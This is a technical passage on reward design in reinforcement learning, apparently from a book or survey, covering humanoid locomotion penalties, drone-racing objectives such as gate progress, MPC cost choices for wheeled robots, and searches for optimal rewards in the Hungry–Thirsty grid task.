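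Popov and colleagues got those early successes without a bonus by starting each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack, so the arm sometimes began with the brick almost in place. All ten agents learned the full task from the plain stacking reward within 1 million steps, while agents with the full set of shaping rewards and ordinary starting positions needed up to 10 million. The method requires a trained controller or a human demonstrator. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reached a similar result by making the training environment easier, which helped agents more consistently than either one-time bonuses or rewards based on distance.

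## A running humanoid: what a speed objective leaves out

A reward for matching a commanded speed is already dense, because a legged robot's speed can change at every time step. The robot therefore needs no bonus for partial progress, and in simulation it can learn to match the command in minutes. But it can move at a given speed in many ways, some of which would damage a real robot.

In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). The human record is 9.58 seconds. However, a sprint time doesn't measure what happens after the finish line, and TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* calls stopping safely the biggest challenge.

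### The right speed, the wrong gait

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, rewarded a simulated two-legged walker for nothing but the speed of its torso. If v is its forward speed and c the commanded speed, the reward at each step is

r = (5 × min(v/c, 1) + 1) / 6

A walker that stands still earns 1/6, and one that moves at the commanded speed or faster earns 1, whatever its posture. After 500,000 steps of training, the walker had learned to drag the top of its torso along the ground. A simulated four-legged robot with a similar reward learned to vibrate its legs. Each earned about as much as a policy with a usable gait, so the reward gave the agent no incentive to change, however long it trained.

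Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, describe one humanoid that flails its arms as it runs and another that rolls along the ground. They also describe the usual remedy, in which the designer trains a policy, watches what it does, adds a reward term for something like energy use or an upright torso, and repeats the process until the robot moves as intended. Language models can now write such terms too.

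A real robot brings further requirements. Simulated motors do not normally overheat and simulated gears do not wear out, so a policy can apply high torque constantly, or reverse its commands a hundred times a second, without penalty. The policy may also come to depend on the simulator's exact friction, causing the robot to fall over on a real floor.

### Penalties that belong to the task

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run. The robot has 18 joints, but they held the arms still and let the policy control only the ten in the legs. Their baseline reward for matching the commanded velocity is

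10 × exp(−|v − c|² / 0.5)

An exact match earns 10 per step, an error of 0.5 m/s earns about 6.1, and an error of 1 m/s earns about 1.4. Turning at the commanded rate earns up to 5 more.

The rest of the baseline consists of penalties. The robot loses reward for using torque, with an extra penalty above 80 per cent of a motor's limit, and for bending a joint close to the end of its range. If it tips by about 45 degrees, hits itself or moves implausibly fast, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends.

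The reward also penalizes jerky commands. The policy sends each joint a new target angle every hundredth of a second, and the main penalty for each joint is 0.001 times the square of the rate at which its target changes, in radians per second. If all ten targets move by 0.03 radians (about 2 degrees) in one step, the robot loses 0.09. If they move by 0.3 radians, it loses 9, nearly as much as it earns for perfect speed, so moving by vibrating the legs now brings a large penalty.

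These penalties complete the specification, because the designer doesn't want a robot that runs at the right speed but burns out its motors. Some shaping rewards, by contrast, only guide learning. To tell the two apart, the designer can ask whether the term would still be needed if the agent could find the best policy without help. The designer would still need a torque penalty, but could probably drop a bonus for lifting the feet at the right moment, since a robot has to lift its feet to run well anyway.

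Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. That is desirable for a hint, but a torque penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal. If the designer subtracted reward for each increase in torque and added it back for each decrease, the adjustments would cancel over a run, and a gait that overheats the motors would rank as high as before.

### The same three terms in two forms

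Jeon and colleagues compared the baseline alone with two versions that added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and symmetrical legs that point straight ahead. The direct version rewards the robot at every step for its current posture, while the potential-based version rewards it for the change in posture since the previous step. With the weights they chose, the robot earns 11 points per step for a perfect posture in the direct version, compared with at most 15 for moving as commanded. In the potential-based version, it earns nothing for holding that posture.

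They trained each reward set ten times, using 4,096 simulated copies of the robot. Each run took around half an hour on one graphics card and covered about 98 million steps across all the copies, or 11 days of simulated running. To keep the comparison fair, the scores include only the baseline reward.

| | Baseline alone | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | Middle | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
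| Variance between runs | 2.03 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| Legs | Turned inward | Corrected | Corrected |
| Average body height | Not given | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

With the baseline alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, and it often fell or otherwise ended the attempt during fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, less than it had in earlier work on grids and other small problems.

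Its lower variance is suggestive, but ten runs per group is a small sample. Under a standard F-test, if two methods were equally variable, one would show at least twice the variance of the other about three times in ten.

The 0.60-metre target for body height was a guess that Jeon and colleagues picked by hand, and the directly shaped robot matched it almost exactly. The other robot ran with its body 4 centimetres higher and scored slightly better on the baseline reward. If the target is only a hint about how to run, the robot should be free to depart from it. Direct shaping would be the right choice if the robot had to fit under a low beam, because height would then be part of the task.

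The two kinds of shaping differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues added one term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times the normal value. Performance changed little with potential-based terms, but high weights on direct terms led the robot to perfect its posture at the expense of the baseline reward. Directly rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, since a runner naturally sways and leans into turns. At ten times its normal weight, that reward gives 50 points per step, over three times the maximum for moving as commanded. They conclude that the main benefit of potential-based shaping is easier tuning.

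### Why the legs straightened

The potential-based terms corrected the gait, which is puzzling. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimum, even an undesirable one, so if inward-turned legs were optimal under the baseline reward, it should have preserved them too.

One possible reason is that the guarantee did not strictly apply. Jeon and colleagues discounted the return at γ = 0.99 but set γ to 1 in the shaping reward, which they acknowledge gives up policy invariance. Their shaping reward therefore equals the discounted form that the theorem covers plus a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), or 0.01 × Φ(s′), at every step. The bonus from all three terms together is at most 0.06 points, compared with 15 for moving as commanded. A bonus this small could settle a near tie between two gaits but could not outweigh a clear preference.

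They made this change because training was unstable with the discounted form. Discounting produced a bonus for standing still on Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, but it produces a penalty here because the potentials are positive. Under the discounted form, even a robot that improved its posture from 0.995 to 1 would lose 0.005.

A likelier explanation for the straighter legs is that the inward-turned gait was never optimal. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this gait persists because it gives the robot sideways stability, which helps it avoid falling early in training. The potential-based policy also scored slightly higher on the baseline reward, which points to a failure of learning rather than a fault in the reward. If so, the shaping helped the agent find a policy that was already better under the baseline reward, as the theorem allows. The margin was small, though, so the two gaits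 may be nearly tied. Training the straight-legged robot further on the baseline reward alone would help settle this, because its legs should turn inward if the reward favours that gait.

Xing and colleagues show that training can select among gaits that earn nearly the same reward, without any change to the reward itself. They recorded the simulated robots walking properly under a conventional controller and mixed these recordings into the agent's training data. When the recordings made up a quarter of the data, the walker learned an upright gait in all five runs with each of two algorithms, and the four-legged robot learned to trot in all five runs. The trot resembled one trained with 21 reward terms. Larger shares of recorded data did not produce regular gaits.

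Xing and colleagues expect the influence of the recordings to weaken with longer training, and preliminary results support this. A designer who needs a particular gait is therefore safer specifying it in the reward.

### Shortening the list

Rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., 2025). *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid, which needs an extra penalty to keep its arms under control.

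Researchers usually group these terms by what they measure. *FORGE* (2026) has separate groups for the task, the timing of steps, the shape of the gait and general regularisation. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides its reward into a task part, for following commands, and a style part, which penalises both excessive torque and vertical motion. Excessive torque can ruin a motor, while a little bouncing may be harmless, so a designer cannot tell from these labels which terms are safe to remove.

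Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten reward terms, adding one only if the robot needs it. Their robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a suitable height and not falling. It loses reward for extreme joint positions, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt commands to its joints. Training for 15 minutes on one graphics card produced policies that let two commercial humanoids walk on rough ground and withstand pushes. Training this fast also makes it practical to test which terms matter.

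The penalties start at low weights and increase as the robot learns to stay upright longer. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) similarly raises its penalties from zero and reports that their exact weights then matter less. A penalty that is part of the task has to reach its full weight, unlike a shaping bonus, which can fade out.

On a real robot, even speed can be hard to reward. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, note that a robot cannot measure its body's velocity without external motion capture or a well-calibrated estimator. They instead reward the robot for following a commanded pattern of acceleration, which an onboard sensor can measure. Two humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of data.

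### Limits and tests in place of weights

A shorter list still needs weights, and it is hard to know in advance how many points to deduct for each joule of energy. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried nine energy penalties for BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall. Low penalties did not reduce its energy use, and high ones made it unstable and prone to falling.

They replaced the penalty with a limit, such as 60 joules for a 24-second walk at 0.1 m/s. The algorithm still subtracts a weighted energy cost from the reward, but it adjusts the weight λ during training. In the simplest version of the method, the update is

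λ ← max(0, λ + β(E − b))

where E is the energy used, b the limit and β a step size. With β = 0.001 and a limit of 60 joules, a policy that uses 100 joules raises the weight by 0.04, and one that uses 50 lowers it by 0.01. On the real robot, the resulting policy used 2.3 times less energy than one trained with a fixed penalty.

The designer still has to choose the limit, but joules are easier to reason about than reward points. Huang and colleagues set limits only on energy and left-right asymmetry and kept a dozen ordinary reward terms, because training became less stable when they added more constraints.

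Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and dropped the reward altogether. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs, had to stand up from a random pose. They required it to finish upright and level, never fall, keep its body off the floor and swing its legs slowly. The algorithm adjusted the weight of each requirement. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the same policy worked on the real robot.

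Five hand-written rewards failed on this task. The best of them gave a reward for each improvement in pose, much as potential-based shaping would. But all five consisted only of a pose term and a penalty for falling, and Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every possible reward would fail.

A weighted reward can also let a robot make up for failing one requirement by doing well on another. In a standard simulated task, a two-legged walker must run at 8 m/s with its torso upright and at least 1.2 metres high. Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is

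(3 × height + upright) / 4 × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

An upright robot earns 0.85 with a height score of 0.8 and full speed, but only 0.83 with full height and a speed score of 0.8. Crouching is therefore worthwhile if it makes the robot fast enough. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2025) found that an agent trained on this reward kept its torso upright but too low.

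One method replaces the formula with a pass/fail test for each requirement. It compares pairs of attempts and prefers the one that passes more tests. It breaks ties by favoring the attempt that passes the harder tests, and then by comparing continuous measurements such as speed. It learns a reward for each step from these comparisons. The walker then met all three requirements, though its movement was less steady.

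### Imitating human motion

A recording of a person running specifies many details at once, from the height of the feet to the swing of the arms. *BeyondMimic* (2025) rewards a humanoid for matching recorded human motion and adds only three penalties, for straining its joints, issuing jerky commands and colliding with itself. These penalties reflect requirements of the robot's hardware, which a recording of a human can't provide.

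*OmniRetarget* (2025) finds that five reward terms are enough if the recorded motion is clean. Earlier systems needed extra terms, such as rewards for the timing of foot contacts, partly to compensate for errors in the recordings.

Human and robot bodies differ, so researchers have to adapt the recordings. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single human demonstration to suit the physics of their robot, which then ran outdoors at up to 3.3 m/s. The full-size humanoid in *Push the Limit* (2026) used 268 seconds of human motion and ran 100 metres in 14 seconds.

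Few suitable recordings exist of people sprinting. According to *SPRINT* (2026), this scarcity can destabilise adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from a person's and rewards the robot for movements it classifies as human. *SPRINT* instead extracts rhythmic patterns from 14 seconds of walking, jogging and running, and its simulated robot reached 6 m/s.

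Imitation rewards have loopholes too. *SuperMimic* (2026) explains that if the person in the recording brings two body parts close together without letting them touch, a robot can earn more reward by pressing its own together. The contact damps the random variations in the robot's actions, so its movements match the recorded speeds more closely.

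## Drone racing: which substitute for lap time to train on

In drone racing, a small four-rotor aircraft must fly through a series of gates in a fixed order. The stated objective is the shortest lap time. Unlike running speed, lap time is known only when the lap is over, so designers give their drones a substitute to optimise. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three substitutes on the same track.

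### Why a drone cannot plan its fastest lap in flight

A computer could search for the commands that minimise the finishing time, given the drone's physics, its maximum thrust and the order of the gates. The search would have to choose when to pass each gate as well as how to fly between them. With a full model of the drone this takes hours, but the drone in the experiments needed a new command every hundredth of a second.

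The drone also cannot replay commands computed in advance, because small errors from air resistance or a weak battery build up until it crashes. It needs a controller that reacts to where it actually is.

Two of the three substitutes use *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller simulates a short stretch of flight, finds the plan with the best score, carries out only the first command, then plans again from the new position.

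In *trajectory tracking*, a computer works out the fastest lap in advance and the controller keeps the drone close to it by minimising

J = Σₖ (‖xₖ − x_ref,k‖_Q + ‖uₖ − u_ref,k‖_R)

Here xₖ is the drone's state at step k of the plan, uₖ is the command, and "ref" marks their values at the same moment of the precomputed lap. The double bars stand for a sum of squared errors, weighted by Q for the state and R for the commands. Lap time no longer appears in the formula, so it penalizes a drone for being ahead of schedule as well as for being late.

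*Contouring control* keeps the path but drops the schedule:

J = Σₖ (‖eₖ‖_Q + ‖ωₖ‖_R) − ρθ_N

The error eₖ is the drone's deviation from the path, ωₖ is its rotation rate, and θ_N is its progress along the path by the end of the plan. The weight ρ sets how much accuracy the controller trades for speed.

The third substitute, *gate progress*, has no reference path. At each step the agent receives

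r(k) = ‖gₖ − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖gₖ − pₖ‖ − b‖ωₖ‖

where gₖ is the centre of the next gate and pₖ is the drone's position. The first two terms give the number of metres by which the drone has just got closer to the gate. The last is a small penalty for rotating, with b = 0.01. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10. Song and colleagues trained a neural network on this reward in simulation, using PPO.

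### Fast laps and finished laps

All three methods used the same simple "nominal" model of the drone for planning or training. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model with a delay and random variation in thrust and drag added, on a more realistic simulator, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

| Test | Trajectory tracking (MPC) | Contouring control (MPC) | Gate progress (reinforcement learning) |
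|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | No time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Tracking is the fastest method on the nominal model, but it fails more than half the time. The fastest possible lap uses all the power the motors have, so a drone that drifts off course has no spare power to correct the error.

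Control engineers can avoid the crashes by planning for less thrust than the motors can deliver. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with this margin had a 100 per cent success rate on a real drone, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was much faster than this cautious controller but less reliable in this test. On a more powerful drone, the learned policy later completed all 15 laps.

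### Changing the optimiser or the objective

The learned policy differs from the other two in both its objective and its optimisation method, so Song and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the two effects.

The first experiment kept the tracking objective and replaced MPC with reinforcement learning. The learned policy followed the reference less accurately than MPC did, so reinforcement learning was evidently not the better optimiser. Both completed the lap in about 4.9 seconds on the nominal model, and both failed on the realistic one.

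Song and colleagues then kept the learning algorithm and changed the objective, training one policy to track the reference and another on gate progress. Neither was trained with randomly varied physics, which might otherwise have explained an advantage. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate. They conclude that reinforcement learning wins because "it optimizes a better objective".

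The tests support this for the objectives they compare. They do not include classical control with gate progress, because classical control methods cannot optimise that objective. The choice of optimiser therefore still mattered, since it determined which objectives the researchers could use.

### Adding up gate progress

Song and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning can optimise the task "directly", but they list gate progress among the proxies for lap time, which they say is too sparse for credit assignment. Gate progress is still more direct than a reference trajectory. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on another racing drone, calls its own progress reward "a dense shaping signal".

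The difference shows when the rewards are added up. Suppose a drone starts 12 metres from a gate and flies through its centre. If it gets 0.1 metres closer at each step, the progress rewards are

(12 − 11.9) + (11.9 − 11.8) + … + (0.1 − 0) = 12

The intermediate distances cancel at any speed. If Dᵢ is the distance to gate i when it becomes the target, and eᵢ is the drone's distance from its centre on passing through, the total for a lap is

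Σᵢ (Dᵢ − eᵢ)

With seven gates 12 metres apart, a lap earns about 84 points, whether it takes 5 seconds or 50. Passing one gate half a metre off-centre changes the total by at most one point.

The other reward terms do little to encourage speed. At 100 steps per second, with rotation measured in radians per second, the rotation penalty comes to one point per radian turned, however quickly the drone turns. The penalty may even be smaller for a slow lap, which needs less tilting. The bonus for finishing is the same for slow and fast laps.

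An undiscounted agent whose attempt ended after one lap would thus have almost no reason to hurry. Discounting and a fixed episode length each give an agent a reason to fly faster. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps per second, steady progress over the 84 metres is worth about 16.7 points in a 5-second lap and 14.0 in a 6-second lap. With a fixed episode length of 15 seconds, a drone that keeps lapping covers 252 metres at the faster pace and 210 at the slower one. Song and colleagues let attempts run to a maximum length, so their agent had both incentives.

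But discounting can also make an agent hurry at the wrong moment. Suppose one plan reaches the next gate after 1 second but leaves it at a bad angle, and reaches the gate beyond after 2.2 seconds. A second plan reaches them after 1.1 and 2.1 seconds, which is better for the lap. If the gates are 12 metres apart and both drones then continue at 11 metres per second, the plans are worth about 11.4 and 11.1 points at γ = 0.99, so the agent prefers the slower one. At γ = 0.999 they are worth 109.9 and 110.8, so it prefers the faster one.

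The gate-progress reward is nearly a difference in potential, where the potential is minus the distance still to fly, but it omits the γ that the theorem requires. The omission is useful because, with γ included, the progress rewards would cancel even under discounting, and the only remaining incentive to fly fast would be the discounted bonus for finishing. A designer who wanted the theorem's guarantee would need to add the shaping reward to a true time penalty, such as the −1 per step that worked for robot arms.

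Race-car researchers have arrived at the same reward from a different direction. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) starts from the dashboard display that tells a driver how far ahead of or behind a reference lap they are. If the reference car moves at a constant speed v₀, the time gained in a step of length Δt is

Δs / v₀ − Δt

where Δs is the distance covered along the track. Since Δt and v₀ are constants, the reward reduces to Δs, the progress made. But the constant matters if the attempt ends at the finish line. On a 1,000-metre track with v₀ = 20 metres per second, a 45-second lap gains 5 seconds on the reference and a 60-second lap loses 10. Without the constant, both score 1,000.

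### Lap times, caps and opponents

Some recent systems do train on lap time. In *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025), each step is a whole lap, and the reward is a constant minus the lap time, with no discounting. Since the number of laps is fixed, the return ranks strategies exactly by total race time. This works because the agent gets feedback after every decision, whereas a drone makes about 500 decisions in a 5-second lap before it gets a lap time.

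*Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) combines the two approaches for a drifting car. The car receives rewards at each step and a final reward that shrinks exponentially with the gap between its lap time and a precomputed optimum, such as 46 seconds on a karting track.

The most successful racing drones still use progress as a reward. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that defeated three former human world champions (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). The drone's reward includes gate progress, a bonus for each gate and several penalties. It also caps the progress that counts in one step, to make slower policies fly more safely. At one point per metre and a cap of 10 metres per second, a drone that covers 12 metres in one second earns only 10 points. The cap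 therefore makes the total depend on speed, but it favours flying slower.

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) modifies the reward for drones that steer by camera. Progress towards a gate is rewarded in full only if the camera faces the gate squarely, but moving away is always penalized in full. The distances therefore no longer cancel when the rewards are summed, and the total depends partly on where the camera was pointing.

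Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, removed progress from the reward. Their drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind an opponent, and 50 for completing a lap first, minus penalties for crashes and fast rotation. When a drone trained alone, it flew slower laps with this reward than with one for gate progress, averaging 5.29 seconds rather than 4.76 on a simple track and 6.42 rather than 5.68 on a harder one.

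Adding obstacles to the simple track reversed the result. The drone now had to move away from a gate before reaching it. The drone trained on progress never completed a run, while the one trained on the sparse reward completed 98 per cent of its runs. On the harder track with obstacles, both failed every time. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failure to the progress reward, which they say discourages detours, but a drone that backs off and returns regains nearly all the points it lost, so a successful detour should still earn more than staying stuck. More likely, the agent failed to discover the detour, much as the straight-line potential failed to guide agents through the gap in the lava.

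Training two drones against each other improved the results. In simulated races without obstacles, a drone trained this way beat one trained alone with a reward for progress in all 50 races on the simple track and 42 of 50 on the harder one. In tests with real drones, it was the only one to finish the simple track with obstacles, though each pairing flew only three races there.

Competing against an opponent made the drone fly faster. On the harder track, it averaged 5.9 metres per second while its rival was still flying and 5.3 after the rival had crashed. After the crash, the drone could fly at a safer pace and still collect the rewards for leading.

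### A robot that stops beside its target

The squared errors in trajectory tracking are the usual choice of cost in control engineering. For some vehicles, they are unsuitable even for the simple task of reaching a fixed point. Müller and Worthmann (2017), in *On quadratic stage costs for mobile robots in model predictive control*, studied a wheeled robot that can drive forwards or backwards and turn, but cannot slide sideways. It has to reach a given position and face a given direction. If x and y are its distances from the target along and across that direction, θ is its heading, v its speed and w its turning rate, a typical quadratic cost is

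x² + y² + θ² + v² + w²

with a positive weight on each term. This cost is zero only when the robot is at rest on the target, and a controller that plans infinitely far ahead will bring it there. Müller and Worthmann show that this fails for every finite planning horizon. As Coron, Grüne and Worthmann (2019) explain in *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity*, the proof finds starting points arbitrarily close to the target from which the only optimal plan is to stay still. The controller then replans from the same place, gets the same answer, and the robot never moves.

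If the robot faces the right way but is 1 centimetre to one side of the target (y = 0.01), it can correct this by turning 0.1 radians, driving 0.1 metres, straightening up and reversing, as in parallel parking. During the manoeuvre, x and θ reach about 0.1, and each adds about 0.01 per second to the penalty. Standing still adds only y² = 0.0001 per second. The robot would have to stand still for minutes to build up as much penalty as the manoeuvre adds, so a controller that plans 10 seconds ahead will not attempt the manoeuvre.

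A longer horizon reduces the error but does not remove it. The manoeuvre adds a penalty roughly proportional to the offset y and saves y² per second, so an offset a hundred times smaller needs a horizon a hundred times longer. Weighting squared errors more heavily at the end of the plan does not remove the error either, however large the weight, because that saving is also proportional to y².

Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*, repaired the cost by changing the powers:

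q₁x⁴ + q₂y² + q₃θ⁴ + r₁v⁴ + r₂w⁴

where the q's and r's are positive weights. The 0.1-metre excursion now adds about 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 per second, the same as the 1-centimetre offset. The two costs also shrink at the same rate, so one sufficiently long horizon works for every offset, and Worthmann and colleagues prove that the robot then reaches its target. In simulations with a horizon of 37 steps, *Optimization Based Solutions for Control and State Estimation in Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2018) found that both costs brought the robot close, but only the new one brought it all the way.

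Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, extended both the failure and the repair to cars and to robots pulling one or two trailers. They give a general condition for the failure. If G(x₀) lists the directions in which the vehicle can move at once from state x₀, a quadratic cost with weights Q leaves it stuck at suitable points near the target where

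x₀ᵀ Q G(x₀) = 0

To first order, no immediate movement reduces the error. This happens when the wheeled robot is directly to one side of the target.

Like the arm that could not plan its way around a barrier, the robot fails because its horizon is limited. Müller and Worthmann note that a different kind of final cost could also solve the problem, since it can account for what happens after the plan ends. Their theorem does not cover discounted reinforcement learning, but discounting may carry a similar risk because it limits the total value of saving y² per second. For a small enough offset, the agent would again do better by staying where it is.

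## Hungry–Thirsty and automated reward design: searching for a reward that trains well

The drone researchers compared three substitutes for lap time. In a small enough task, a computer can try thousands of training rewards and keep the one whose agent does best on the stated objective. One early search used a simulated animal that needs food and water.

### A reward for not being thirsty

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put an agent in a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random and then fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but only if the agent is not thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. The objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not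 hungry, and thirst does not count.

Thirst therefore matters only because it stops the agent from eating. If the food is 5 steps from the water, the agent reaches it without getting thirsty about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At 16 steps, the figure is 19 per cent.

Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define it. They tried 3,240 combinations, training agents with Q-learning on each. This was the best:

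| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row, which penalises thirst by an extra 0.04 per step, matters most. Agents trained on this reward spent more time not hungry than agents trained on any reward that depended on hunger alone. Every reward that beat the hunger-only ones penalised thirst in this way, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Agents trained on some other rewards spent much more time not thirsty, but those rewards made avoiding thirst so valuable that the agents did not eat often enough.

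A hunger-only reward gives the agent no feedback on drinking until it has walked to the food and eaten, while the thirst penalty gives feedback immediately. In theory, Q-learning would eventually find the best policy from the hunger reward too, so the penalty helps because the agent's lifetime is limited.

The simplest reward, positive when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that because this reward is never negative, the agent misses the extra exploration that occurs when initial value estimates are too high.

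In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes, but only after the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions included a small incentive to open boxes. Agents trained with it learned to open the boxes while they were still empty, so they could eat as soon as food appeared.

### The optimal reward problem

Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call this search the *optimal reward problem*. Let A be a learning agent, 𝓡 the set of rewards the designer can choose from, and F(h) the score that the designer's objective gives to the agent's whole history h. The optimal reward is

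r* = argmax over r in 𝓡 of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that A produces when it learns from r, and E averages over chance and over the environments in which the agent might find itself. In Hungry–Thirsty, A is the Q-learning agent, 𝓡 contains 3,240 rewards, F counts the steps without hunger, and the environments differ in where the food and water are.

Unlike potential-based shaping, the optimal reward problem does not require the reward to preserve the task's optimal policies. Each reward is scored only by what one particular agent does when trained on it, including its mistakes while learning, so r* depends on the agent as well as the task. If 𝓡 includes the objective, training on r* does at least as well on average as training on the objective, provided the search measures the scores accurately.

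F can also be an objective that is not a sum of rewards, such as the Sharpe ratio, which weighs an investment's performance against its risk. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) extends the problem to such objectives, with a method that alternates between fitting a reward to the overall score and training a policy on that reward.

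### Why a limited agent may need a different goal

An agent can do better on an objective by pursuing a different reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain this by the agent's limits. An unlimited agent trained on the objective would choose the behaviour with the highest expected score, so no other reward could improve on it. A real agent can choose only from the behaviour it can find with its planning depth, memory and training time, and a different reward may lead it to better behaviour.

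Sorg and colleagues present the claim about unlimited agents as a conjecture, but it is true by definition if "unlimited" means that the agent always finds the best policy for the objective. Experiments are needed to determine whether a separate reward helps agents with realistic limits.

In one of their experiments, a bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid. The three rows are corridors connected only at their left ends. One worm is always at the far end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see the worm until it reaches the worm's square, and it does not remember which corridors it has checked. It learns a model of the grid and can plan any number of steps ahead, but the model makes predictions from the bird's current observation alone, as if that were the full state of the grid.

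The objective gives 1 for each worm. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards it for doing things it has not done recently. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second term.

| Agent | Average steps per worm |
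|---|---|
| Trained on the objective | About 116,000 |
| Moving at random | 167 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 13 |
| Able to track which corridors it has checked | 9 |

The agent trained on the objective did far worse than one moving at random. It probably kept returning to where it last ate, the one place the next worm never appears. The added reward sends the bird to corridors it has not visited lately. But calculating c requires a record of the bird's past actions, so the reward also supplies some of the memory that the agent lacks.

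In another version, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moved at random and no reward could help. With eight or more steps, it could plan its way to a worm from anywhere, and the objective alone worked as well as any other reward. In between, the added term helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

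### Thirty experts and one small grid

Most designers search for rewards by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, an hour to work on Hungry–Thirsty. Each participant chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train and adjust agents before submitting a final choice. The first 12 participants used the 6 × 6 grid, and the rest an easier 4 × 4 grid.

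Sixteen of the 30 final rewards encoded the wrong task. Twenty-five of the rewards led to the right policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 1 for being neither, and 0.5 for being only one of the two. Under these reasonable-looking values, when food and water are in opposite corners of the 4 × 4 grid, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. If it reaches the food before getting thirsty, it can eat about ten times, gaining at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 points over staying at the water. It must then walk back thirsty, which can take 9 steps at 0.55 less per step than drinking, a loss of 4.95 points. The trip barely breaks even when it succeeds, and about six times in ten the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the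 food. When the walk takes only 3 steps, the agent loses 1.65 points on the return, so the trip is worthwhile.

Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how participants chose the reward values. In 83 per cent of sessions, participants ranked how good it was to be in each state. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, which is what the agent maximises. The published driving rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked had a similar fault.

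Many participants also *overfitted* their rewards, choosing ones that worked with one learning setup but not with others. Booth and colleagues looked for this in the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In their example, the agent trained on the abandoned reward avoided hunger for about 28 steps per 200-step episode, and the agent trained on the submitted reward did so for less than one. The test is fairly easy to fail, because doing worse with a single algorithm is enough and the participant may have chosen different settings from those used in the test.

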